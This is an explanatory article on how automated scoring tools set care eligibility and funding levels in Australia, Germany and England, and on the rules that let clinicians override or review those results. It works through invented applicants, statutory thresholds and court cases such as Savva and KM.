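# Clinician override and accountability in automated eligibility and funding assessments

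## What are these assessments, and why were they automated?

An automated eligibility or funding assessment turns a record of someone's health and daily abilities into a decision about care. A trained person collects the record, usually by interview. A scoring rule, formula or predictive model then converts it into hours of home help, a yearly budget, a place in a queue or a date on which payment stops. Australia funds much of its aged care at home this way. Several US states do something similar for home care under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and some US insurers use predictions to decide how long to pay for a patient's stay in a nursing facility. Many disputes over these tools start when a professional who has examined the person thinks the result is wrong. The rules may or may not let the professional change it.

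### One applicant, from referral to letter

Joan, an invented applicant, is 82, lives alone and has had two falls. The steps she goes through are those of the Australian system in mid-2026, and most come from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026). Anyone aged 65 or over can qualify for an assessment. The threshold is 50 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and for people who are homeless or at risk of homelessness, according to GEN Aged Care Data's *Assessments for aged care*, an official statistics page.

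Joan's GP refers her through the website of My Aged Care, the government's entry point to aged care. The web form suggests either a home support assessment, which non-clinical assessors carry out for people with entry-level needs, or a comprehensive assessment, which clinical assessors carry out for people with more complex needs. At this early stage, a triage delegate at the assessment organisation can still choose the other kind if they give a justification.

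An assessor then visits or, as the journalist Lauren Liao notes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, phones. Joan's assessor, a nurse, works through the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire in 13 sections with an algorithm attached. Where possible, she has to watch Joan do things as well as ask about them, so she asks Joan to demonstrate getting in and out of the shower.

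When the nurse finalises the questionnaire, her answers lock and the software returns a funding level. Support at Home, the programme that replaced Home Care Packages in November 2025, has eight ongoing levels. In mid-2026, level 1 was worth about A$10,700 a year and level 8 about A$78,100. The software places Joan at level 5, about A$39,700. The nurse thinks Joan needs level 6, about A$48,100, but she is not allowed to change the result because the department considers that unlawful.

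The nurse sends a support plan to an assessment delegate, who acts for the System Governor, the Secretary of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Clinical delegates can approve any level. Under the department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), non-clinical delegates can approve only entry-level home support, equipment and home modifications. Joan's delegate works from the file and has never met her. The delegate can return the questionnaire to the nurse once to have a wrong answer corrected, but has nothing to correct if every answer is right and the level still looks too low.

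A second algorithm uses seven criteria from the questionnaire and Joan's client record to put her in one of four priority categories: urgent, high, medium or standard. Joan then receives an outcome letter, which may include a support plan, referral codes and a notice of decision, according to Eastern Health, a public health service. She learns from the letter that she has been approved, but she doesn't have funding yet. She gets another letter when the government allocates her funding, and from that date she has 56 days to sign an agreement with a provider, or 84 if she asks for an extension.

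### The people and the terms

The nurse in this story is the assessor, the trained person who examines the applicant and records the answers. Assessors are often nurses or allied health professionals such as physiotherapists. The delegate is the official with the legal power to make the decision, and may not have met the applicant. Joan's case has no clinical reviewer, a clinician who signs or checks a decision from the file. That role matters mainly at insurers, above all in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US public health insurance for older people.

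A classification is the level or group a person is in, and it fixes the person's hours or budget. An override is a professional's replacement of the tool's result with a different one. Joan's nurse wants an override. If she had ticked "walks unaided" by mistake, she would want to correct that answer instead. An input error is a wrong or missing answer in the assessment. A model error is a wrong result from correct answers, and it is caused by the tool's rules, weights, thresholds or code. Correcting the questionnaire fixes input errors but not model errors, for which the remedy is an override.

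Joan can also object after the decision. She can seek an internal review, where the body that made the decision reconsiders it, or a merits review, where an independent tribunal decides the case again on the facts. She may not get level 6 from either, because the reviewer may have to apply the same rules as the delegate.

### Eligibility, level and place in the queue

A tool can determine whether someone gets help, how much, or when. Australian law treats the first two as separate decisions, although Joan receives both in a single letter. In an internal email from October 2025, later released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials wrote that the delegate approves access to services under one section of the Aged Care Act and decides the classification level under another. The classification algorithm affects both decisions, because "ineligible" is one of its possible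 results. Priority comes from the separate algorithm. The separation is greater in residential care, where, after a delegate approves someone for a nursing home, a second assessment with a different instrument determines what the government pays the home.

The three decisions are also updated differently. Joan's priority category recalculates automatically if, for example, her client record changes to show that she now lives alone or has no fixed address, but her level stays the same until someone reassesses her.

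Priority can matter as much as level, though public argument has concentrated on level. In 2024–25, under the previous programme, the median wait from approval to the start of home care was 245 days, according to GEN Aged Care Data. Under today's budgets, a person at level 8 who waited that long would receive about A$25,700 worth of care in the first year after approval, less than the A$29,700 or so that a person at level 4 would receive if their funding started at once.

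Assessors use their professional judgement in the priority calculation when they record whether the client needs urgent services. The manual gives indicators of urgent need, such as a carer in crisis or repeated hospital admissions after falls. That answer is one of several factors, so the assessor can influence the priority category but does not choose it.

### Three kinds of tool

The IAT's classification algorithm is a fixed scoring rule that people wrote in advance. It assigns a level to each combination of answers about washing, walking and memory. Anyone with the rule and the answers can work out the result by hand. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing calls its version "a set of business rules" and states that the same clinical characteristics will always produce the same level.

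A statistical formula takes its weights from past cases. An analyst collects what an agency spent on earlier clients and looks for the weights that bring the formula's predictions closest to those amounts. For example, a formula with made-up figures might give each person a yearly budget of $8,000, plus $3,000 for each daily task they need help with, plus $5,000 if they live alone. A man who lives alone and needs help with four tasks would get $25,000. That is roughly the average for past clients like him, so the agency spent more on some of them. If the agency underfunded past clients, the formula will underfund new ones too.

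Machine-learned models differ from statistical formulas by degree. Both are based on past cases, but a machine-learned model has many more adjustable parts, and a training procedure finds the patterns in the data. An insurer might use such a model to predict that a patient with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing facility. Often nobody can give a short list of reasons for that number.

These labels describe how a tool runs and can hide the fact that it was built from both past data and expert opinion. The department built its classification algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial and refined it with more than 200,000 from 2024–25. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts also scored how much support someone would need based on their assessment answers. The resulting algorithm applies a fixed rule, and the department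 insists that it is not artificial intelligence. The policy scholar Laura Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, also describes the tool as rules-based but thinks this is irrelevant to the ethical problems.

She is largely right about override. Each kind of tool, whether a hand-written rule or a trained model, uses a limited list of answers, and two people with the same answers get the same result however much they differ in other ways. An assessor who knows something the list omits therefore has the same difficulty with every tool, but the argument she can make depends on which kind it is. With a fixed rule, she can point to the condition that misfires, and with a formula, she can show that her client is far from the average. With a learned model, she may have only her own opinion to offer against a number.

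### The case for standardising

Officials most often justify automation by saying that different assessors give similar people different amounts. The department wants decisions "not influenced by individual discretion or subjective judgment", which it presents as important for equity and public confidence. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has defended the new system by pointing to A$4 billion that he says the old one allocated incorrectly. Davy accepts that this may well be true. The total alone isn't enough to tell how much of the misallocation came from assessors disagreeing with one another, and consistency alone would fix only that part.

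The second reason, and probably the stronger one, is money. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department has said aged care funding is limited and that standardising is a way to share it out consistently. Under a capped budget, giving more to one applicant leaves less for the others. If assessors moved 10,000 people from level 5 to level 6, the extra cost would be about A$84 million a year, enough to fund some 2,100 people at level 5. An assessor who visits Joan does not meet the people who could have received that money. A fixed rule also lets a finance ministry forecast what a given population will cost, which is difficult when assessors have open discretion.

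The cap is a political choice, though, and some legislators reject it. A Senate committee called rationing through packages "fundamentally at odds with a rights-based aged care system" in its concluding comments (Parliament of Australia, *Chapter 9*). It cited over 200,000 older people waiting for a package or an assessment.

Those queues are themselves a reason to automate. Assessors completed 524,000 aged care assessments in 2024–25. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for one, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the national auditor's outline of a possible audit, ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*. The case for a scoring tool is weaker here than it sounds, because the software returns a level in moments but people are waiting for a visit, which an assessor still has to make. After approval, the delay is mostly a wait for funding. In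 2024–25 the median time from approval to the assignment of a package was 204 days. An algorithm can change the order of that queue, but only more packages or fewer approvals will shorten it.

The remaining argument for automation is that a written rule makes decisions easier to check. When an assessor picks a level by judgement, an auditor or an unhappy applicant sees only a conclusion and perhaps a paragraph of explanation. With a written rule, anyone can redo the calculation and find the step that went wrong, provided the agency publishes enough for outsiders to do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that public information did not adequately explain how answers become results, and used the phrase "technological black box". The department had released details of the classification algorithm earlier that month. The Ombudsman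 welcomed them but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a result.

### The case against

The oldest objection to automated assessments is that they serve people in unusual circumstances badly. Davy draws on Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of frontline public workers such as teachers and social workers. Lipsky argues that these workers use discretion because rules are always incomplete, resources are short and every client is different. Without discretion, an assessor can respond only to what the tool asks about. Two women might give identical answers about washing and walking, though one has a daughter next door and the other's daughter is about to move overseas. A longer questionnaire can catch that case, and the IAT does take account of carers, but some cases will always fall outside it. Davy concludes that consistency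 is not the same as fairness. The counterargument is that discretion can also be unfair, since it can favour applicants with articulate families or sympathetic assessors. Only evidence can show whether professionals make exceptions for the right people.

A more practical worry is missing information, because the level depends on answers that in turn depend on how the interview is conducted. The trade publication The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that some organisations were conducting all their assessments by phone or telehealth to clear backlogs, and that one had asked an older couple to assess each other's care needs during a call. The department replied that most assessments since December 2024 had been face to face. Even so, an assessor on the phone cannot watch someone climb into a shower, and the resulting level does not show that it came from a less complete interview.

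The questionnaire's components have limits too. The IAT includes 11 validated tools, meaning tests that researchers have checked against other evidence, for things like memory, mood and mobility. Each has an error rate, and the Open Forum article argues that the errors compound when the tools are combined. They don't always compound, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. But one small error can move a person across a nearby boundary between two levels, and the difference between levels 5 and 6 is worth about A$8,400 a year. More seriously, the article says that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. The Ombudsman's investigation also did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or how often people received a wrong one.

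Assessors have described feeling "handcuffed" by the new system. Davy connects this to how a calculated result appears neutral, which makes a nurse's disagreement look like bias. Even when the rules permit overrides, an assessor may never change a level because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's result without enough scrutiny. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) therefore calls for transparency and review alongside human oversight.

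Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Davy borrows the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally serious decision by attributing it to an algorithm. In Joan's case, the nurse recorded the answers and disagreed with the level, the delegate approved the level but had no power to raise it, and the officials who wrote the rules had never heard of Joan.

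## How does a clinical assessment become a funding level?

Most scoring tools convert assessment answers into scores, use the scores to pick a classification, and assign a budget to each classification. An error at any step changes what the person receives, but the assessor sees only the first step in full.

Germany's long-term care insurance is the easiest example to follow because parliament set the weights and thresholds in section 15 of Book XI of the Social Code (SGB XI). Anyone with the assessment answers can redo the calculation. Australia's IAT works similarly, but one layer is much harder to recalculate.

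### Germany: points and care grades

Since January 2017 Germany has placed people who need care in one of five care grades, with grade 5 for the greatest need. The grade depends on how independently someone manages daily life, and cognitive and psychological problems count alongside physical ones. The previous system counted the minutes of help a person required. According to the *Pflegeratgeber*, a care guide from the rural district of Hochsauerlandkreis, those minutes no longer affect the grade.

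An assessor works through six areas of life, called modules. In the self-care module, the assessor rates activities such as washing and dressing from 0 (independent) to 3 (dependent), with extra points for eating, drinking and using the toilet. These ratings add up to a raw score between 0 and 54, which a table in the statute converts into weighted points. For example, a raw score from 8 to 18 gives 20 weighted points, and one from 19 to 36 gives 30.

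The weights limit how much each module can add to a total of 100. *Neues Begutachtungsinstrument* (2016), a health insurers' brochure from the AOK-Bundesverband, lists maximums of 40 points for self-care, 20 for coping with illness and treatment, 15 for everyday life and social contacts, and 10 for mobility. The other 15 points are for either cognition or behaviour and mental health, whichever module scores higher. Under the thresholds introduced in 2017, grade 1 starts at 12.5 points, grade 2 at 27, grade 3 at 47.5, grade 4 at 70 and grade 5 at 90.

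Karl, an invented applicant, has 5 points for mobility, 7.5 for cognition, 20 for self-care, 5 for coping with illness and 7.5 for everyday life:

5 + 7.5 + 20 + 5 + 7.5 = 45

This puts him in grade 2. If his self-care were one step worse, it would count for 30 points instead of 20, which would raise his total to 55 and put him in grade 3. In 2025 a person whose family cared for them at home received €347 a month at grade 2 and €599 at grade 3, a difference of about €3,000 a year.

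Moving up a band can depend on a single answer. If Karl's raw self-care score is 18, he is one point short of the next band, and he would reach it if the assessor rated him "mostly dependent" instead of "mostly independent" at putting on his trousers. If his raw score is 8, he could get ten points worse without any change to his grade. He is also close enough to grade 3 that one step in mobility, worth 2.5 points, would put him in it.

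The weights cause a different problem at the top of the scale. Someone who is paralysed but has no cognitive, behavioural or psychological problems gets none of the 15 points for that part. Their total cannot exceed 85, however much care they need, and grade 5 starts at 90. The statute makes an exception for what it calls special combinations of need. A person with a specific and exceptionally high need for help that makes special demands on nursing can receive grade 5 with fewer than 90 points. The statute leaves the criteria to the national guidelines for assessors, the Medizinischer Dienst Bund's *Richtlinien des Medizinischen Dienstes Bund zur Feststellung der Pflegebedürftigkeit* (2024). In practice the exception covers people who have lost the use of both arms and both legs. Parliament in effect corrected one model error in advance, but assessors can't use the exception for other kinds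 of equally unusual cases.

### Australia: the IAT's three layers

Section 81-10 of the *Aged Care Rules 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) sets the criteria for Support at Home, which combine two scores with a yes-or-no test. The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48, and a higher score means the person manages more alone. The needs met score runs from 0 to 36 and is higher when more of the person's needs are already met, for instance because a partner cooks. The yes-or-no test is whether the person has significant "compounding factors", such as memory problems or incontinence, that add to their need for care.

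Functional questions cover everyday tasks. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Guidance framework for home care package level user guide* (2024), written for the previous programme, gives as examples eating, bathing, toileting, shopping, preparing meals and housework. It classes swallowing difficulties, sensory problems and falls as physical health matters instead.

The table below shows the result for every combination under the rules as the minister made them in September 2025. "Entry level" means the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, which provides basic services without a personal budget. The government has amended the rules often, and the November 2026 version on the Federal Register of Legislation is the fifteenth compilation, so some cut-offs may have changed.

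| Functional independence | Needs met | No significant compounding factors | Significant compounding factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | 0–36 | Entry level | Entry level |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | Entry level | Entry level |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | Entry level | Level 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
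| 0–24 | 29–36 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

The functional independence score affects the funding level most. Suppose Joan, the applicant whose nurse wanted level 6, scores 25 for functional independence and 22 for needs met, and has significant compounding factors. She gets level 5. If she scored 24 for functional independence and nothing else changed, she would get level 8. Joan can't get level 6 whatever her functional independence score, because a person with her needs met score and compounding factors can only be at entry level or at level 1, 3, 5 or 8.

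There is a case for a jump this large, because the lowest functional band covers scores from 0 to 24, over half the scale, and a typical person in it may be far more dependent than someone who scores 24. A budget that suits the middle of the band will look generous for someone at 24. But one point on one scale can be worth about A$38,400 a year to Joan, and it's hard to believe that any interview measures function that precisely.

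Compounding factors have a smaller effect. Section 81-7 of the rules lists six groups of questions that feed into them:

- cognition, together with medical conditions and medications
- social circumstances
- bladder and bowels
- the carer's profile
- psychological state
- physical health and frailty.

Significant compounding factors add exactly one level for anyone who scores below 35 for function, and nothing for anyone who scores 42 or more. A woman with dementia who can still wash, dress and cook might therefore get only entry-level services, unless her difficulties also show up in her answers about function.

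Neither section sets out how six scores become a yes or a no. A common approach is to multiply each score by a weight, often fitted to past cases by regression, then add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. For residential care, the rules at least name the study behind the method, by the University of Wollongong's Australian Health Services Research Institute. They have no matching section for home support, so outsiders must rely on the details the department released in October 2026.

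A yes-or-no test also loses information. Someone who barely passes the cut-off gets the same extra level as someone with advanced dementia, severe depression and no carer.

### What each level is worth

The funding level determines the person's yearly budget. The table below gives the budgets as at 20 March 2026, as listed by the consumer website Best Aged Care Australia (2026), rounded to the nearest A$100. The government indexes these budgets and made the *Aged Care Amendment (July and August Indexation and Other Measures) Rules 2026* later in the year, so budgets at the end of 2026 may be slightly higher.

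| Level | Yearly budget (A$) | Loss if placed one level lower (A$) | Loss if placed two levels lower (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,700 | 10,700 (whole budget) | – |
| 2 | 16,000 | 5,300 | 16,000 (whole budget) |
| 3 | 22,000 | 5,900 | 11,200 |
| 4 | 29,700 | 7,700 | 13,700 |
| 5 | 39,700 | 10,000 | 17,700 |
| 6 | 48,100 | 8,400 | 18,400 |
| 7 | 58,100 | 10,000 | 18,500 |
| 8 | 78,100 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

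At a hypothetical price of A$100 for an hour of care, someone wrongly placed at level 7 instead of level 8 loses almost four hours of help a week. Someone wrongly placed at level 1 instead of level 2 loses only about one hour a week, but that is a third of the level 2 budget. People who lose Support at Home altogether can still receive entry-level services.

Setting the prices is a separate decision from setting the levels, so even if a tool ranked everyone perfectly by need, they could all still receive too little funding. Officials had not finished the pricing when they began building the classification. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the data from the 2023 trial, described the mapping from recommended services to funding as "still a work in progress". Its review is included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a freedom of information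 release.

### Where errors enter

If the level looks too low, Joan's nurse first has to work out whether the cause is an input error or a model error. A result can go wrong in at least seven ways, some far easier for an assessor to notice than others.

A wrong answer is the easiest error to notice. Joan might tell the nurse that she showers alone when a neighbour stands by in case she falls. Because the bands are narrow, a small mistake like this can change the result. In the band from 25 to 29, two of the five possible scores are one point away from a different band. The nurse can catch this input error by rereading the form before she finalises it, and Joan's family might catch it if someone shows them the answers. In June 2026 the government changed how errors in assessments can be corrected. HelloCare judged the change insufficient in *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules,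 but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), and the change does not address model errors.

An unasked question can do as much damage. Assessors use many of the IAT's validated tests only when a person meets specific criteria, so one wrong answer early on can cause them to skip a whole test. In the 2023 trial, assessors used two incontinence scales and a depression scale in under 3% of the 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people didn't meet the criteria. That explanation works less well for the cognition tests, which assessors seldom used in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of the tests' importance. If a scoring rule treats a missing memory test as a normal result, a person with memory problems looks healthier than they are. Assessors know which tests they skipped, but may not know how skipping them affects the funding level.

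A question missing from the form is an error in the model, unlike a question the assessor skips, which is an input error. Germany's instrument before 2017 had gaps of this kind. The Bundesrat's *Drucksache 354/15* (2015), the bill that replaced the instrument, records the criticism that it concentrated on help with bodily tasks and did not properly capture the needs of children, the demands of illness and therapy, or how people organise their days and social lives. Assessors who visited these people could presumably see what was missing, but adding the questions required a new law.

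The assessor may also record something important in free text, where it has no effect on the funding level. At a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of assessors was if they couldn't override the algorithm and their qualitative input wasn't taken into account. His question assumed that free text doesn't count, and the criteria in section 81-10 support that assumption because they consist entirely of scores. If Joan's nurse types "daughter moves overseas in March", the note may help whoever plans Joan's care, but it can't change her level unless a scored answer changes too. German assessors also record information about housekeeping and activities outside the home that doesn't affect the grade.

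An assessor can easily notice this model error because she wrote the note and can see that the level doesn't reflect it. She may be tempted to compensate by rating Joan slightly worse at bathing. Joan would get a level closer to her real needs, but her record would be false. The department refines its algorithm using past assessments, so false answers could also distort later versions of the tool.

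Wrong weights are much harder to detect. The nurse sees that Joan's level seems low, but that could have many causes other than incontinence counting for too little. Weights are least reliable when they are based on little data. For each of the incontinence and depression scales, the analysts had results for fewer than about 660 people, three per cent of the trial, and both bladder and bowel problems and psychological state are among the compounding factors. The later refinement used far more assessments, which should have helped if assessors were using the scales more consistently by then. One issue in an Idaho dispute over disability budgets was the quality of the past cases used to build the formula.

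A badly placed threshold is easier to find, at least for an assessor who knows the scores. She can see from the table that her client missed the next band by a point, but not whether the threshold should be somewhere else. In the IAT, the needs met cut-off shifts by a point or two between functional bands, which looks more like the result of fitting the rule to data than a clinical principle. Any threshold will leave somebody just on the wrong side, so a near miss is not an error in itself. Better evidence of a misplaced threshold would be that people just above and just below it turn out to need much the same care, but an assessor who sees a few clients a day is unlikely to have that evidence.

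Coding mistakes can occur even when the written rule is sound. A programmer might type "less than 24" where the rule has "24 or less", and everyone who scores exactly 24 would land in the wrong band. An assessor would notice only if she worked out the level by hand. For the IAT, she could do most of this with the table, but she would have to trust the software's handling of the compounding factors. The department does test its software. The documents it released include a May 2025 email with a daily report on user acceptance testing, in which staff try out a new version before release. But testing can miss mistakes, and in Arkansas a lawsuit revealed mistakes in the software that set home care hours.

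Calibration to a budget is the hardest part for an assessor to see. An agency with a fixed budget can set thresholds and prices so that expected spending stays within it, whatever people need. If 1,000 people had Joan's exact scores, raising the top of the lowest functional band from 24 to 25 would cost about A$38.4 million a year, so a finance ministry has good reason to care where the threshold is set. According to Taylor Fry, the department planned to use the trial data for budget costings as well as for the classification. That does not prove that anyone moved a threshold to save money, and a government has to estimate what a programme will cost.

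Open Forum raises the possibility that the algorithm systematically sets funding lower than experts would. If so, every assessor in the country might notice that levels seem low, but each would see only her own clients. Testing this would require asking experts to set levels for a large sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, then comparing their levels with the algorithm's.

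## What kinds of override rule are there?

Override rules differ most in what happens when no professional steps in. Under a strict rule the tool's result becomes the decision, while under a loose one it has no effect until someone decides how to use it. The first six rows of the table below are ordered from least discretion to most. The last row describes a one-way rule, which treats approvals and refusals differently and can be combined with several of the others.

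| Rule | Who may depart from the result | Grounds | Direction | Evidence | Cost in time or scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | Nobody | None, though assessors may correct wrong answers | – | Proof that an answer was wrong | None for staff, but the applicant has to seek a review |
| Listed situations | Assessor or delegate | The person fits a description in the rules | Whichever the rules specify | Proof of fit, such as a diagnosis | Small |
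| Escalation | Central reviewer, at the assessor's request | The result looks wrong for this person | Up or down | A written case | Delay, plus the assessor's time |
| Written reasons and monitoring | Assessor or delegate | Professional judgement | Up or down | Reasons specific to the person | Time to write them, and managers track who overrides |
| Indicative budget | Official or panel that sets the final budget | The figure does not match the cost of the care needed | Up or down | A care plan with costs | A check in every case |
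| Advisory tool | Team of professionals | The person's needs as a whole | Up or down | A reasoned recommendation | Several professionals' time in every case |
| One-way rule | Clinical reviewer | Clinical judgement that the person does not qualify | Only refusals need a clinician | The clinical record | A clinician's time for each refusal |

### Rules that let the tool's result stand

Joan's nurse worked under a ban on overrides. A ban takes no staff time, but it leaves every model error in place until the agency changes the tool or an applicant wins a review.

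A list of exceptions fixes the errors that rule-makers know about. Germany's exception for people who have lost the use of both arms and both legs is one example. Assessors can apply such a list quickly and will rarely disagree about who qualifies, but it can't help people whose situation the rule-makers didn't foresee.

Under an escalation rule, the assessor writes up the case and a central reviewer decides. Because the reviewer sees disputed results from many assessors, they may notice that many fall just below the same threshold. But the reviewer usually works from a file. If Joan's nurse distrusts the level because of how unsteady Joan looked getting out of the shower, she has to describe that to someone who wasn't there, and Joan has to wait for the answer. Australian aged care has examples of both listed exceptions and escalation.

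With a full override, the nurse would change the level herself and record why. Her note about Joan's daughter moving overseas would then be a reason for raising it. Written reasons also help the tool's designers. If fifty assessors raise the level for people with the same combination of answers, either the weights are wrong or the assessors share a bias, and someone can investigate which.

### England's indicative budgets

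Many English councils use a resource allocation system (RAS) to work out what social care for a disabled or older adult should cost. A RAS converts assessment answers into points and points into money. The result is an indicative budget, a starting figure that the council must check against the person's needs. Someone therefore always has to set the final budget, even if they agree with the indicative one.

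The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Savva) v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2010). Rafaela Savva had several serious health problems, lived alone in a basement flat and was virtually housebound. She completed a questionnaire twice in 2009 with help from her social worker, who also wrote a separate assessment each time. The council's RAS turned her points into a weekly sum using a formula based on existing care packages in the area, so her figure depended on how her needs compared with other residents'. A panel then set the budget after reading the questionnaire, the formula's figure and the assessment.

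| | July 2009 | December 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 16 | 22 |
| Formula's weekly figure | £82.91 | £112.21 |
| Panel's weekly budget | £170.45 | £170.45 |

The panel gave her about twice the formula's figure in July and about one and a half times the formula's figure in December. The December assessment listed 11 hours and 15 minutes of care a week, which implies a price of about £15.15 an hour. At that price, the formula's £112.21 would have bought less than seven and a half hours. The panel could see the shortfall because it had the social worker's assessment, which the formula did not use. A panel with only the questionnaire would have had little basis for choosing a different figure.

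The table also shows a drawback of discretion. Savva's health got worse between July and December and the formula's figure rose by 35%, but her budget stayed the same. The council said its July figure had been too generous, and the High Court judge accepted this. Discretion had protected her from a low calculation, but it also cancelled the increase the calculation would have given her.

Her lawyers argued that the council had a duty to meet her needs in full and so could not start from a figure that ranked her against other people. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the council had used the figure only as a starting point. A council may consider its resources when deciding whether it needs to arrange help. Once it decides that it does, it has an absolute duty to provide the services or enough money to buy them. The High Court judge had understood the council's own barrister to accept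 that there would be "a persuasive argument" against using such a formula alone. Mitchell, in *Testing a council's use of a resource allocation system*, took the High Court's decision to mean that councils should keep their discretion.

Savva's argument about reasons was more successful. The council's letter gave her the total without the calculation, and the judges held that fairness entitled her to know how the council had reached that figure. In a simple case, a list of services, their timings and the assumed hourly cost would be enough. The panel had to provide or approve the reasons in writing, so a conversation with the social worker was not enough. The council objected that it had some 5,000 recipients. At 15 minutes each, the explanations would take 1,250 hours, less than one full-time post for a year. The court also suggested that the council could comply with less work by offering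 reasons promptly to anyone who asked.

In the other main case, the gap was much larger. An independent expert put the cost of care for a disabled man known as KM at £157,000 a year. Cambridgeshire County Council classed his needs as critical but offered about £85,000. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the council's RAS could produce at most £61,000 of that, and a second calculation, the Upper Banding Calculator, supplied the rest. Mental Health Law Online's *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire CC* summarises the Court of Appeal's view that the link between needs and money must be rational but need not be mathematically exact.

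KM lost again in the Supreme Court in 2012. According to the case digest *KM, Regina (on The Application of) v Cambridgeshire County Council*, the justices found it rational to use both systems and thought that any flaw in how the council applied them would have worked in his favour. In *Councils told to do their sums properly* (2012), Disability Rights UK nevertheless welcomed the judgment because it required councils to be transparent and stopped them from using a RAS as the sole factor. That protection is real but limited, since KM's council did go beyond its RAS, mostly by running another formula, and still offered him little more than half of the expert's estimate.

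KM's case also weakened the duty to explain. The Supreme Court criticised how Cambridgeshire had presented its reasoning but accepted explanations that the council gave afterwards. A council that explains a budget badly may therefore be able to correct the explanation once someone sues. This doesn't help people who never sue, who most need a clear letter because they have nothing else to go on.

Both cases arose under a 1970 statute that the Care Act 2014 has since replaced for adults in England. Councils still use indicative budgets and are supposed to share the figure at the start of care planning. One council's procedure, tri.x's *Setting an Indicative Budget* (2024), calls it a "ball-park" amount that the final budget may exceed or fall below. Under the *Care and support statutory guidance*, a council may consider cost when deciding how to meet eligible needs, but not when deciding whether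 to meet them, and it should not set arbitrary upper limits. The government last revised the guidance on 30 October 2026 to reflect system changes, fix links and correct minor grammar, according to the update log on the Department of Health and Social Care's *Care Act 2014* (2016) page.

Joan's situation would be easier to deal with under these rules. The guidance tells councils to record which needs a carer is meeting and to consider planning in case that arrangement breaks down. The council need not pay for the help Joan's daughter provides while she is still providing it. When she leaves, the council has to meet any eligible needs that nobody else is meeting, whatever the formula originally produced.

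### The NHS Decision Support Tool

England uses an advisory tool for a decision with higher stakes, which is whether an adult qualifies for NHS continuing healthcare. This is a package of care outside hospital that the health service pays for in full. Adults qualify if they have a "primary health need", a legal test that depends on the nature, intensity, complexity and unpredictability of their needs. Those who don't qualify may have to pay towards care from their council.

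The Decision Support Tool is a structured form that uses no formula or trained model and produces no score. It must be completed by at least two professionals, either from different healthcare professions or one from healthcare and one who assesses social care needs for a council. The team rates the person in 12 domains, such as breathing, mobility and cognition. The levels are no needs, low, moderate, high, severe and priority, but only four domains go up to priority.

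Under the *NHS continuing healthcare decision support tool guidance* (2022), one priority rating or two severe ratings should normally lead to a recommendation that the person is eligible. One severe rating combined with needs in several other domains may also be enough, as may a number of high or moderate ratings. If the person is refused in either of these last two cases, the guidance requires clear reasons. It also rules out arithmetic such as treating two moderate ratings as equal to one high rating.

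There is no total score, so nobody can fall short because of how the points add up, as a paralysed person can in Germany's basic scoring. The twelfth domain covers significant needs that the other 11 don't, so a team can consider an unusual need without waiting for a new law. The team can also take account of deterioration that it reasonably expects in the near future.

The team makes a recommendation, but the integrated care board, the local NHS body that plans and pays for services, makes the decision. Its role resembles that of Joan's delegate. The *National Framework for NHS Continuing Healthcare and NHS-funded Nursing Care* restricts the board far more than the team. The board should depart from a recommendation only in exceptional circumstances and for clearly stated reasons, and no one may reject it alone. The board can return a form that is incomplete or that doesn't support its own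 conclusion, but not because its staff would have judged the same evidence differently. In effect, these rules protect the judgement of the professionals who assessed the person from being overridden by officials who didn't.

These rules come from the 2022 editions. The health department has since updated the Decision Support Tool and two related forms, according to Dementia Community's *NHS continuing healthcare guidance documents published* (November 2026), so details of the form may differ. The framework's principle is that the tool "cannot directly determine eligibility" and that professionals should exercise judgement in every case.

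Relying on judgement can make decisions inconsistent, though. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found wide regional variation in eligibility, spending and practice, according to a summary in TRFT Library & Knowledge Service's *All or nothing?* (2026). Some variation is to be expected, since some areas have older and sicker populations. But the Trust called the system inconsistent, and officials elsewhere cite inconsistency as a reason to take discretion away. A national form with detailed guidance evidently hasn't removed the inconsistency.

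### One-way rules

Under a one-way rule, a tool can approve a request without human involvement, but only a clinician can refuse one. Some US laws on health insurers reserve refusals for clinicians. The reasoning is that a wrong approval costs the payer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care. The rule also saves clinicians time. If a tool approves 800 of 1,000 requests, they have to read only the other 200.

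A refusal is hard to define. If a doctor asks for 20 days in a nursing facility and the insurer's tool approves 12, the tool has refused eight days, but the insurer may record the case as an approval. Tools that assign levels make this harder. At level 5, Joan is approved for one budget and also refused the larger one at level 6. A one-way rule protects people in her position only if it counts any result below the assessor's recommendation as a refusal.

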